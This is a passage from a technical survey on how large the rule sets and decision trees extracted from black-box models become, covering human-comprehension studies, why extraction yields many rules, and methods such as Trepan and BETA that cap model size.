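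The form of a model can matter as well as its size. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). In that study's credit-scoring task, people preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them than with the alternatives, according to *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer report on the alien experiments. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) cites the 2011 study as evidence that complexity, as well as format, can affect accuracy, response time and confidence.

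Only one of these experiments used trees extracted from a black box. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained neural networks to classify mushrooms and wines from six features, then gave 340 people a surrogate to help them predict the network's classifications. Some saw a tree, some the weights of a linear model, and some a mixture of the two. The trees had a depth of 2 or 3, which allows at most four or eight leaves. The difference in depth had no significant effect.

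Whether people could see the tree mattered much more. With it in view, they predicted the network correctly in 79% of cases for mushrooms and 75% for wines, compared with 64% for both from memory. The surrogate agreed with the network in 90% of the cases shown, so following it perfectly would have given 90%. In earlier interviews, one student described remembering a threshold of 0.72 as 0.56. If people cannot reliably remember a tree with at most eight leaves, contemplating a whole model at once is a very demanding standard that few extracted models will meet, whereas working through a tree on the page is considerably easier.

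### When a readable model does not help

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone on the ordinary apartments. The models were linear formulas, not rules, but the design separates the effect of a model's size from the effect of seeing it.

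In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, behind even those who saw no formula. A second experiment with 750 new participants found the same pattern. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, but it is stronger evidence that size matters than anything in the alien experiments. It suggests that seeing a whole model, even one with only eight weights, can make people worse at guessing its predictions than seeing none of it.

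The other results are less encouraging for short models. Participants who saw the two-feature formula did not follow the model's advice more closely than those who saw an eight-feature black box, although following it would have improved their estimates. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see a formula corrected this error less than those who could not.

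The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment's unusual features. In their fourth experiment, they added a note saying that the apartment was an outlier, and the difference essentially disappeared. A short model can therefore be easy to follow without making its errors easy to notice. Most people inspect a model to find out whether something is wrong with it, so this weakens the case that a short model helps inspection. It does not show that large models are better for finding errors. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula also made the least accurate price estimates for ordinary apartments.

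### Understanding, preference and belief

Lage and colleagues cite work by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) and by Elomaa as finding that larger models can be more interpretable than smaller ones. But Slack and colleagues point out that Allahyari and Lavesson measured perceived understandability. Their participants judged how understandable the models were but were not tested on whether they could use them. A small tree may also score badly because it contradicts what people already believe about the subject, rather than because they can't follow it.

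Johannes Fürnkranz, who works on rule learning, has argued that a longer rule can be more convincing than a shorter one. Suppose one rule predicts that an applicant will fail to repay a loan if her income is at most 30,000, and a second rule adds the conditions that she has missed two payments and has no savings. The second rule takes longer to check and covers fewer people, but a loan officer might well find it more persuasive because each extra condition looks like a further reason for the prediction.

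This is a serious argument against making rules as short as possible if the aim is to get people to accept a model. It is weaker if the aim is inspection, because an auditor is trying to find out whether the model should be believed, and a rule that is persuasive for reasons unrelated to its quality makes that harder. The argument is also about the length of each rule, so it doesn't directly support models with many rules.

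People's opinions of a model are an unreliable guide to whether they understand it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data, and found that users' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them anticipate the model's output. Lage and colleagues, by contrast, found that ratings of difficulty followed response times, but they warn that this may be specific to their participants, who were paid a fixed amount and so earned more per hour when they answered quickly.

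A recent study by Lumadjeng and colleagues suggests that people can prefer some forms of a model to others even when they understand them all about equally well. The researchers started with an equation for predicting loan default that multiplied together 42 features, reduced it to seven features, and then rewrote it in three simpler forms: a verbal rule, a scorecard that adds up points, and a tally that counts how many conditions hold. They did the same for a model of online fraud. Whichever form people saw, they correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of answers, but they rated all three rewritten forms as easier than the equation.

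Preferences differed by profession. People who worked in finance or risk chose the verbal rule in 57% of cases, while AI researchers chose one of the point-based forms in 72%. The survey had only 36 respondents, and none of them saw the original equation with 42 features, so it provides evidence about the form of a model but almost none about its size.

The finding by Kulesza and colleagues (2013) is harder to dismiss because it concerns understanding. They varied how sound (free of false statements) and how complete (free of omissions) the explanations of a recommendation system were. According to Lage and colleagues' summary of the study, completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of how the system worked. This is a problem for small extracted models, which leave out many of the black box's exceptions. Someone who memorised the lender's four-leaf tree would still mispredict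 the black box's decisions on three of the ten test applicants.

However, the study was qualitative and concerned explanations of a recommender, not collections of rules. A complete explanation also helps only those who take it in. The findings of Kulesza and colleagues are best treated as a reason to expect that limiting size has drawbacks. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver and colleagues, 2016) similarly warns that methods that treat comprehensibility as only a matter of size can produce over-simple models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible.

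### From ten rules to hundreds

None of these experiments gave people hundreds of rules, so the claim that people cannot inspect an extracted model of that size is an extrapolation. The largest decision sets in the alien experiments had ten lines, the surrogate trees for mushrooms and wines had at most eight leaves, and the apartment formulas had at most eight features.

If every line continued to add between 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, a question about a single case would take five or six minutes longer with a 300-line decision set than with a two-line one. Lage and colleagues excluded anyone who spent more than five minutes on a question because they assumed that the person had become distracted. The actual difference could be smaller, since readers can scan for the conditions relevant to their case, and software for browsing rules could do some of the scanning. It could also be larger if people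 lose their place or give up. Some participants in Slack and colleagues' study spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network, and the researchers suspect that they persisted only because they feared losing their payment.

The evidence is weakest for reading a whole model, the task that best justifies limiting the number of rules. Every task in these experiments was about one alien, one apartment or one set of inputs. No participant had to search a model for signs of discrimination or for an error like the one about asthma. Lage and colleagues say future work needs to connect their simple tasks to real ones such as finding errors.

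Large models are still probably hard to read in full. The time needed to read every rule once grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules, but checking how the rules interact can take much longer. In a decision set, any two rules might apply to the same case and disagree, so a reader who wants to rule out contradictions by hand must check *k*(*k* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, where *k* is the number of rules. That is 45 pairs for ten rules and 44,850 for 300. Rules read off a tree never overlap, so an auditor can skip this check, but she would still have to read and remember all 300 rules.

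Language models can get through long lists of rules at little cost, and researchers already use them in place of human participants to test whether explanations help a reader predict a model's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which replicates and extends one such test, warns that the language models can bypass the explanations. A more basic problem with using them to study size is that a loan officer may not be able to cope with 300 rules even if a language model easily can.

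The experiments therefore support the direction of the third premise well, at least for time, though they hardly test it at the sizes where it matters most. People are very unlikely to inspect 300 rules as well as ten. But the experiments do not identify a size at which inspection becomes impossible, and they cannot show whether 30 rules would be acceptable and 60 too many.

### Miller's seven items

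People sometimes suggest limiting an extracted model to about seven rules, a number that comes from psychology. In 1956, George Miller argued that a person can hold about seven items in working memory at once. Lage and colleagues mention this as a reason to think that explanations should respect some limit on capacity, which is a weaker claim than that a model should have about seven rules.

Miller's claim does not support that conclusion, partly because it is about memory, and a reader with the rules on a page does not have to hold them all in mind. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that participants did much better when they could see the tree than when they had to recall it. Miller's limit is most relevant to Lipton's strictest standard, under which a person contemplates the entire model at once. It is much less relevant to following one path, because the reader can forget each test after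 checking it.

The claim also doesn't specify what counts as an item. Miller allowed an item to be a "chunk" of any complexity. Someone who recognises the names of American agencies can read the nine letters CIAFBINSA as three items. The lender's tree has four rules, which contain eight conditions in total but only three different tests. The tree is within the limit if a reader treats each rule or each test as a chunk, and slightly over it if they treat each condition as one. An experienced loan officer might see "low income and new in the job" as one familiar type of applicant, while a newcomer would see two separate facts.

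Grouping does not always help. People took longer to use the alien decision sets when these included named concepts, even though each name replaced a longer definition with a single word. The agencies' initials are easy to remember because people already know them, but readers have to learn any concept that an extraction method invents.

Miller's number is some evidence that people can keep only a small number of items in mind, but it doesn't establish seven as the right maximum for the number of rules. The alien experiments included decision sets with two, five and ten lines and found no significant fall in accuracy.

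## Why extraction yields many rules when nothing limits it

The last premise in the case for a limit is that extraction without one produces large models. Without a limit, the size of the extracted model depends on how many rules it takes to imitate the black box. That number can be very large even when the black box is simple. Some functions cannot be expressed in a short set of rules, and conditions that test one feature at a time fit slanted boundaries badly. The data also affect the number of rules, because more labelled cases support more rules and some features apply to very few cases.

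### Functions with no short set of rules

Suppose the lender's black box is a network with a single unit and 11 yes-or-no inputs, each of which is a warning sign such as a missed payment. Every input has a weight of 2, and the unit's bias is 11. Five signs add up to 10 and six to 12, so the network predicts "fails to repay" for any applicant with at least six signs. An ordinary rule can state one way of reaching six, such as "if signs 1 to 6 are all present, predict fails to repay". The number of ways to choose six signs from 11 is

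C(11, 6) = 11! ÷ (6! × 5!) = 462,

so this approach takes 462 rules, with "repays" as the default class.

No smaller set of such rules is enough. Two applicants who each have exactly six signs, but not the same six, share at most five. A rule that applied to both could require only signs they share, so it would also apply to someone with just those signs, who the network predicts will repay. Each of the 462 combinations therefore needs its own rule. A tree needs 924 leaves, because the same argument holds for applicants who lack at least six of the signs.

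The number of rules rises quickly with the number of inputs. "At least two of three" takes three rules, and "at least 11 of 21" takes 352,716. Accepting lower fidelity reduces the number of rules, but the loss of fidelity is large. If all combinations of the 11 signs are equally common, a tree that tests only five of them and follows the majority has 20 leaves and agrees with the network on 75% of applicants. The same kind of tree with nine signs has 252 leaves and agrees on 88%.

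Towell and Shavlik ran into this problem in the early 1990s with a plain search through combinations of inputs, which they called SUBSET. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* describes a complete search as impossible to carry out. Versions that search only some of the combinations tend to return repetitive rules. Many of these repetitive rule sets were M-of-N statements written out in full, which led Towell and Shavlik to search for such statements directly.

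They illustrate the method with a unit that has seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Inputs A, C and F have weights of about 6, and the other four have weights of about 1.

1. Group inputs with similar weights and give each member the group's average, here 6.1 and 1.1.
2. Remove any group that cannot affect the result. The four weak inputs add at most 4.4, so with one strong input the total is 10.5, which is still too low. Two strong inputs reach 12.2 without any help.
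3. Keep the weights fixed and readjust the thresholds.
4. Write what remains as a rule: "if at least two of A, C and F hold, the unit is active".

On the task of recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), this method turned a network with 3,000 links into a short table of rules. On two DNA tasks, its rules made no more errors than the networks, whereas SUBSET's rules made significantly more. But several rules in the promoter table add up weighted counts and compare them with a threshold, and Towell and Shavlik call the table "somewhat murky". The table is short partly because its rules are not ordinary ones. In the lender's case too, a single M-of-N statement, "at least six of the 11 signs", could replace all 462 rules.

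### Slanted boundaries

An ordinary condition tests a single feature, so on a graph of two features, the boundaries between an extracted model's predictions are horizontal and vertical lines. If the black box has a slanted boundary, the extracted model can only approximate it with steps.

Suppose a network predicts "fails to repay" whenever an applicant's debt exceeds her income. Measure both on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume that applicants are spread evenly over the resulting square. The network's boundary is the diagonal. A tree can imitate it by dividing income into *k* equal ranges and, within each range, comparing debt with the income at the middle of the range. The tree and the network then disagree in two small triangles per range. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2*k*) and so an area of 1/(8*k*²). There are 2*k* triangles, which gives

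disagreement = 2*k* × 1/(8*k*²) = 1/(4*k*).

Each range needs two leaves, one for each class.

| Fidelity | Steps | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 10 |
| 99% | 25 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 250 | 500 |

Cutting the disagreement to a tenth takes ten times as many leaves. The number of leaves grows faster when there are more features. If the network compares debt with the average of income and savings, a tree of the same design must divide income and savings into ranges and set a debt threshold for every combination. For 99% fidelity it needs 17 ranges of each, which makes 289 combinations and 578 leaves. For 99.9% it needs 55,778 leaves.

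The network itself is simple. An oblique rule, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, would express either version exactly with one condition, although the reader would have to do some arithmetic.

In *Overpruning Large Decision Trees* (1991), Catlett tested a standard tree learner on almost the same problem. One of ten tasks was to classify pairs of numbers by the sign of their difference, which also gives a diagonal boundary. Doubling the training set from 2,500 to 5,000 pairs cut the error from 2.27% to 1.58%, and the trees became significantly larger. If the pairs had been evenly spread over a square, the smallest staircases with those error rates would have had about 22 and 32 leaves.

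### An unlimited supply of labelled cases

Catlett's learner needed more data before it could add more steps. Tree learners usually use a test to decide when to stop splitting, such as a minimum number of cases in each leaf or statistical significance. When the training set is fixed, the cases eventually run out and the tree stops growing. In extraction, the cases need not run out, because the black box can label as many artificial ones as the user wants to generate.

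The diagonal shows how this affects size. Suppose a learner refines its staircase only while each triangle of disagreement contains at least ten cases. With *n* cases in total and *k* steps, each triangle contains *n*/(8*k*²) cases, so the learner stops at about √(*n*/80) steps. For the same network, that is three steps with 1,000 cases, 35 with 100,000 and 353 with ten million. Going from 35 steps to 353 raises fidelity by only about 0.6 percentage points, but the learner adds them anyway because its stopping rule does not weigh fidelity against size.

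Many extraction methods, including Trepan, work under these conditions. According to *ReasonX*, artificially generated data is still used to train surrogate trees.

The best evidence that more data makes trees larger comes from ordinary tree learning. Oates and Jensen (1997), in *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, built trees on increasing portions of 19 data sets, using five methods of pruning (removing branches that seem to contribute too little). Tree size often grew in proportion to the number of training cases, even after accuracy had stopped improving. With C4.5's default pruning method, accuracy levelled off before all the data was used on 16 of the 19 data sets, and the trees kept growing on all 16. Discarding training cases at random made those trees 38% smaller on average and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

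Catlett had also found that trees keep growing with the training set despite pruning, but judged the extra leaves worth having. Doubling the training set made pruned trees roughly 30% to 90% larger across the ten tasks and significantly reduced the error on every one.

Neither study involved a black box. Real outcomes contain noise, because two applicants with identical records may behave differently. With more data, a learner finds more accidental patterns to fit. A black box, however, always gives the same prediction for the same case. On noise-free data from the Space Shuttle, Catlett found that tree size grew more like the cube root of the number of cases, so doubling the tree would take eight times as many cases. Extracted trees probably also grow more slowly than those of Oates and Jensen, because a black box's predictions lack this noise. They can still become very large, since generating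 another million cases takes only computing time.

### Features that cover few cases

A test of income divides the lender's applicants into two large groups. In text, the typical feature is whether a particular word occurs, and most words are absent from most documents. Behavioural data, such as which of many thousands of web pages each person has visited, are sparse in the same way.

Suppose a firm's black box sorts customers' messages into complaints and others. It labels a message as a complaint when the message contains one of 150 words. Each word appears in 0.2% of messages, and no message contains two of them, so the black box labels 30% of messages as complaints. An extracted list with no rules and the default class "not a complaint" therefore has a fidelity of 70%. Each rule, such as "if the message contains 'refund', predict complaint", adds 0.2 percentage points, so the list needs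 125 rules to reach 95% and 145 to reach 99%.

Real words vary in frequency, so the first few rules would raise fidelity by more than this and the later ones by less. But a rule cannot raise fidelity by more than the share of cases it covers, so extraction would still need many rules unless someone first grouped the words into broader features.

A tree handles such data worse than a list. Its first test separates 0.2% of messages from the other 99.8%, and its second does much the same to the remainder, so the tree becomes a long chain. It needs 151 leaves to reproduce the black box exactly, only one more than the list's 150 rules. But the rule for the last word must also check that the other 149 are absent. Written out as rules, the tree contains 11,475 conditions, compared with 150 in the list.

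### Reproducing every prediction

Some methods are exact, meaning that the extracted model must match the black box on every possible input. These methods cannot stop at 95% or 99% agreement.

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) converts a random forest into the smallest single tree that always gives the same prediction. This can make the model much larger, because a forest counts votes. If a forest has 11 trees, and each tests a different one of the lender's 11 warning signs and votes accordingly, the forest has 22 leaves in total. Its majority vote is the "six of 11" function, so the equivalent single tree has 924 leaves.

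Forests trained on real data are usually less awkward than that. Vidal and colleagues used small forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, and averaged the results over ten training runs per data set. They measured size by both number of leaves and depth, because the tree with the fewest leaves is often not the shallowest.

| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Exact tree with least depth | Least-depth tree after pruning |
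|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS | 46.7 | 37.1 | 119.9 | 31.2 |
| FICO credit data | 47.3 | 39.2 | 71.3 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 | 42.6 | 11.9 | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Pima diabetes | 53.7 | 169.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 214.6 | 450.9 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 227.1 | 567.0 | 32.8 |

On three of the six data sets, the exact tree with the fewest leaves was smaller than the forest, so exactness does not always lead to a large model. On the other three, it had three to 15 times as many leaves as the forest. Finding this tree is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case, and finding the one for breast cancer took 23 minutes. A quicker method took about a second, but its trees had 48% more leaves.

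Most of the leaves in the large trees cover combinations of features that never occur in the training data. Some of these combinations are rare, and others are impossible, such as a pregnant man. The forest still makes a prediction for each of them, and an exact tree has to match it. When Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had training cases on only one side, the average number of leaves fell from 567 to 33, while accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%. The pruned trees are no longer guaranteed to agree with the forest on new cases.

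Exact extraction from neural networks shows a similar pattern. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) uses the fact that each unit in many modern networks is a linear function of the inputs within certain regions. It describes these regions with rules, one layer at a time, until it reaches the output. Lal and Mithal applied it to networks with only nine hidden units, in layers of six and three. The counts below include only rules for the positive class.

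| Data set | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Rules that match a training case | Fidelity of the matching rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

On the income data, 96% of the exact rules match no one in the training set. The full list is about seven times as long as a list with one rule for each of the 1,793 distinct positive cases in that set.

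Part of this length comes from the method, not the network. To save computation, NN2Rules takes the features in a fixed order, and a rule can test a feature only if it also tests all the earlier ones. If a network's prediction on the income data depended only on the ninth feature, one condition would describe it, but NN2Rules would return 54,432 rules, one for every combination of values of the first eight. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that the fixed order breaks rules into narrower pieces. Their counts are therefore an upper limit on the number of rules needed to describe these networks exactly.

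Dropping the rules that match no training case can remove those that reveal a model's mistakes, which an inspector most wants to see. On the nursery data it removed only 38 of 280 rules. Fidelity was still 98.5% over all test cases, but it fell to 53% on the cases the network got wrong. The network was wrong on just 1.2% of test cases, so the 53% figure is based on relatively few cases. It is still a reason for caution when extracting rules to find mistakes.

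A network can also be designed to make exact extraction easy. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) uses truth-table networks, in which each filter (a small unit applied at several positions in the input) receives at most nine yes-or-no values. These values have at most 2^9 = 512 combinations, so a program can list the filter's output for each one and condense the list into a logical formula. Each position where the network applies a filter gives one rule, and the model combines their outputs by voting.

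The resulting models had 42 rules for COMPAS, 288 for the income data and 807 for a set of credit data. A version with simpler voting had 13, 130 and 82 rules, and its accuracy was 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points lower. Each rule is a whole formula, so there is more to read than the number of rules suggests. The 807 rules have a total size of 103,763 by the paper's measure, or about 129 elements each. The rules are also not quite exact, because a final step merges rules that nearly always agree, which can change a few predictions.

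The number of rules in these models increases with the number of features. On two genetic data sets with more than 20,000 features each, Benamira and colleagues obtained 1,064 and 9,472 rules. They say that users can estimate the size of the model before training but cannot set it.

### Rules from a language model

All these networks are tiny compared with a language model. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from parts of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Like other transformers, it contains attention heads, which combine information about the current word with information about earlier ones. The researchers first broke each head's output into features that each become active for particular patterns in the text. They then looked for rules that predict when a feature will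 be active.

Most of the rules pair an earlier word with the current one. For example, one feature is active when "If" appears earlier in the text and the current word is "then". The method scores up to 10,000 pairs for each feature and keeps the best. The "If … then" feature is unusual because that single pair explains most of its behaviour. Most features needed around 100 rules for a good description. Features in higher layers generally needed more, and the rules still fitted them less well.

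The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the 100 passages that activated a feature most strongly from passages that did not activate it at all. It left out weaker activations, which are probably harder to predict.

Some features did not fit this form of rule. One was active at the end of web addresses, but less so if the word "twitter" had appeared, so an accurate description has to mention a word's absence. The lowest of the paper's several figures puts such exceptions at more than a quarter of features in the first layer. Another feature responded more strongly the more often "games" occurred. Pairs of words cannot express counting, which is also the reason the lender's 11 warning signs took so many rules to describe.

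The figure of 100 rules is for a single feature. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of the model's 144 attention heads. At 100 rules per feature, describing that sample would take about 1.4 million rules, and these would not cover the feed-forward layers, which process the information the attention heads combine.

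## Hard limits: setting a maximum number of rules or leaves

With a hard limit, the user first fixes the maximum size of the extracted model, and the extraction method then matches the black box as closely as it can within that size. The limit can apply while a tree is growing, serve as a constraint in an optimisation problem, or determine how many rules to keep after extraction.

### Depth limits and leaf limits

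The simplest way to limit a tree's size is to stop its growth at a maximum depth or number of leaves. The two limits can produce different trees even when they allow the same number of leaves.

Suppose the lender has a new black box, which labels 1,000 applicants as follows:

- Of the 600 with incomes above 30,000, it predicts that 10 will fail to repay, namely those with debts above 40,000.
- Of the 200 with lower incomes and more than five years in the job, it predicts that 70 will fail, namely those who have missed a payment.
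- Of the 200 with lower incomes and at most five years in the job, it predicts that 180 will fail, namely those without savings.

A tree with six leaves reproduces every label. It tests income first, then debt for high incomes or years in the job for low ones, and finally missed payments or savings. With a maximum depth of two, the tree stops after the tests of debt and years in the job. It then has four leaves and disagrees with the black box on 70 + 20 = 90 applicants.

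With a maximum of four leaves and no depth limit, the result depends on which leaves the learner splits first. Best-first growth splits the leaf where a split would improve the tree most. After the income test, the tree makes 150 errors on applicants with low incomes but only 10 on those with high incomes, so the next test splits the low-income group. That leaves 70 errors among applicants with more than five years in the job, so the last test splits that group.

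| | Depth of at most 2 | At most 4 leaves, best-first |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves for high incomes | 2 | 1 |
| Leaves for low incomes | 2 | 3 |
| Longest rule | 2 conditions | 3 conditions |
| Disagreements per 1,000 | 90 | 30 |
| Fidelity | 91% | 97% |

With a depth limit, the tree uses a test on the 10 applicants with large debts and leaves a much bigger group of errors uncorrected. But the limit keeps every rule short, which suits someone who wants to follow a single prediction.

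A depth limit may also allow far more rules than anyone would read. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) extracted trees from a graph neural network that classifies scientific papers by their words and by the papers linked to them through citations. They wanted every rule to be short enough to inspect, so they set a maximum depth of 12, which allows up to 4,096 leaves. On one set of papers, their method returned 72 rules and a rival method with the same depth limit returned 445. On another, they returned 77 and 318. Cavalcante and Rocha concede that reading the whole list is not realistic for these data, and they report the share of papers covered by the ten most widely applicable rules, which on the second set was 80% for their method and 35% for the rival.

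### Trepan

Trepan, which builds a tree by querying a neural network, limits the number of tests in the tree to a maximum the user chooses. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains why this limit makes the order of growth matter. Most tree learners decide whether to split a node by looking only at that node, so they produce the same tree in any order. With a limit on the whole tree, some nodes never get a test, and the order determines which ones. Craven expected this to be normal, because a tree that fully describes a network is often too complex to understand, or even impossible if the network has slanted boundaries.

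The algorithm works as follows:

1. Label the training cases with the network's predictions, and put the top node in a queue.
2. Take the node with the highest score from the queue.
3. Add artificial cases at this node until there are enough to choose a test, and ask the network to label them.
4. Find the single condition that best separates the classes, then try to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N test. Each step adds a condition and either keeps M the same or raises it by one.
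5. Create a node for each of the two outcomes. Query the network about further cases to check whether nearly all cases at the new node belong to one class. If they do, make it a leaf. Otherwise, put it in the queue.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty or the tree has the maximum number of tests.

The score of a node *N* is

*f*(*N*) = reach(*N*) × (1 − fidelity(*N*)),

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The product is the share of all cases that the tree gets wrong at this node. After the income test in the lender's example, the high-income node scores 0.6 × 10/600 = 0.01 and the low-income node scores 0.4 × 150/400 = 0.15. This is the most that fidelity could rise by splitting the node, and the actual gain may be much smaller. If a node contains many errors that no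 available test can separate, it may still come first and use up part of the limit.

The check in step 5 uses a confidence interval. If every case so far belongs to the same class, the number of cases needed is

*n* = *z*²(1 − ε) ÷ ε,

where ε is the share of exceptions to tolerate and *z* depends on the required confidence. For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, *z* is 1.645 and *n* is 52. So the network must give the same answer 52 times in a row before Trepan stops splitting a node for this reason.

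Trepan can return a tree smaller than the limit. Each tree in the growth sequence contains the one before it, and the user can keep the one with the highest fidelity on a separate set of cases. Craven and Shavlik set the maximum at 15 tests in their experiments. The average tree had between 9.2 and 11.8 tests, depending on the data set, compared with 11.2 to 155 for C4.5 trained directly on the data.

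Those figures understate the size of Trepan's trees. The limit applies to tests, but an M-of-N test can contain many conditions. Measured by conditions, Trepan's trees were larger than C4.5's on three of the four data sets. On the promoter data, they averaged 23.8 conditions, compared with 11.2 for C4.5. The exception was the task of recognising protein-coding DNA, where C4.5 needed 155 conditions and Trepan needed 36.

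Stopping growth at the limit can also exclude a very useful test that becomes possible only below one that achieves little by itself. Standard learners such as C4.5 avoid this by growing an oversized tree and then pruning it. Craven acknowledges the argument but reports that Trepan did not seem to have this problem in practice, possibly because one M-of-N test can replace several ordinary ones. That explanation would not apply to methods that use only ordinary tests.

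### Sampling for a tree of a chosen size

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) presented a similar method with ordinary tests, a year before VIPER. It also starts from a single leaf and splits one leaf at a time until the tree reaches the chosen size, but it always splits the leaf whose best test brings the largest improvement. To find each leaf's best test, it draws new cases and labels them with the black box. It therefore does not use up the limit on a leaf with many errors that no test can fix, as Trepan might.

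The new cases come from a statistical model of the training data, a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. An older method drew cases from the whole population and discarded those that did not reach the leaf. If one case in a thousand reaches the leaf, it needs about a million draws to get 1,000 cases. Bastani and colleagues instead draw directly from the part of the distribution that satisfies the tests on the path to the leaf.

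In the earlier example of a slanted boundary, the learner used extra cases to add steps to its staircase. When the size is fixed, it can use them only to choose better tests. Bastani and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, their tree approaches the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build with unlimited data. They also extracted ten trees from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of the nodes matched with 2,000 cases per test and 67% with 20,000, compared with 22% and 25% for the older method. An auditor would have little reason to trust a reading of a tree that changes with every run.

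A shorter workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), compares 31-node trees (15 tests and 16 leaves) built by the sampling method with trees of the same size built by CART, a standard learner, from relabelled training cases alone. The sampling method had higher fidelity on all five problems. The most striking difference came from a policy for balancing a pole on a cart. The sampling method's tree agreed with the policy on 86.8% of test situations and CART's tree on 83.8%, but when each tree controlled the cart, they earned estimated rewards of 190 and 35.6 out of 200. Fidelity counts all disagreements equally, although some may cause the pole to fall and others may be harmless.

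Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, use a size limit for a different purpose, which is to guarantee fidelity. Their method, TREPAC, relies on the fact that there are fewer small trees than large ones. The fewer candidates there are, the less likely it is that a bad one agrees with the black box on a random sample by luck. If |*H*| is the number of possible trees and the extracted tree agrees with the black box on every sampled case, a sample of

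*m* ≥ (1/ε) × ln(|*H*| × ε/δ)

cases is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that fidelity is at least 1 − ε. Ozaki and colleagues set ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of at least 80% fidelity. By their count of possible trees, a tree with three tests needs 124 cases and one with 18 tests needs 321. If the tree may disagree with the black box on a few sampled cases, the number rises.

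They applied the method to language models that fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's birth period, location and occupation. The most frequent rule in the extracted trees was that a nurse is female. The guarantee was not really necessary here, because the template allows only 360 different sentences, and querying the model on all of them would have given the exact fidelity. Some of the study's samples were larger than 360.

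### The limit as a constraint in an optimisation problem

All these methods choose one test at a time and never reconsider it. The alternative is to define the best model of limited size and search for it directly. For a collection of rules *R*, the simplest version is:

maximise fidelity(*R*)

subject to: number of rules in *R* ≤ *k*, and number of conditions in each rule ≤ *w*.

The same formulation works for learning from data if accuracy replaces fidelity. A method for learning small rule models can therefore also extract them from a black box, as long as it uses the black box's predictions as labels.

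Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, use a more elaborate version called BETA. Its output is a two-level decision set, in which an outer condition defines a region and inner rules apply within it. The lender's original tree would have two regions, one for incomes above 30,000 and one for the rest, each containing two inner rules. The problem is:

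maximise λ₁*f*₁(*R*) + λ₂*f*₂(*R*) + λ₃*f*₃(*R*) + λ₄*f*₄(*R*) + λ₅*f*₅(*R*)

subject to: size(*R*) ≤ ε₁, maxwidth(*R*) ≤ ε₂, numdsets(*R*) ≤ ε₃.

The constraints are hard limits. They cap the number of rules, the number of conditions in any region or inner rule, and the number of regions. The width limit applies to the region and the inner rule separately, so a complete rule can have up to 2ε₂ conditions. The five terms in the objective reward the following:

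- *f*₁: few conditions in total
- *f*₂: little overlap between the features that define the regions and those in the inner rules
- *f*₃: few cases that satisfy more than one rule
- *f*₄: many cases that satisfy at least one rule
- *f*₅: few cases on which a rule contradicts the black box

BETA combines hard limits with penalties. The weights λ determine how much each term in the objective counts. Fidelity enters mainly through *f*₅, so the best solution may give up some fidelity to reduce overlap or use fewer conditions, even when the limits allow more rules.

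The user can also choose which features define the regions. Someone interested in patients who smoke can ask for a model divided by smoking. In a small study, Lakkaraju and Caruana asked people questions about a neural network that diagnosed depression. With a general BETA model, people answered 94.5% of questions correctly and took 160 seconds per question on average. A separate group of 11 people, who saw a model arranged around the features in each question, answered 98.3% correctly and took an average of 78 seconds. This suggests that when the maximum is small, users can extract several small models, each for a different question, instead of one for all of them.

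A single limit on total complexity can replace the separate limits on rules and conditions. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) used one for rules learned directly from data, defining complexity as the number of rules plus the total number of conditions in them. A limit of 12 allows three rules with three conditions each or six rules with one condition each, whichever fits the labels better. For trees, the limit is usually on depth or the number of leaves.

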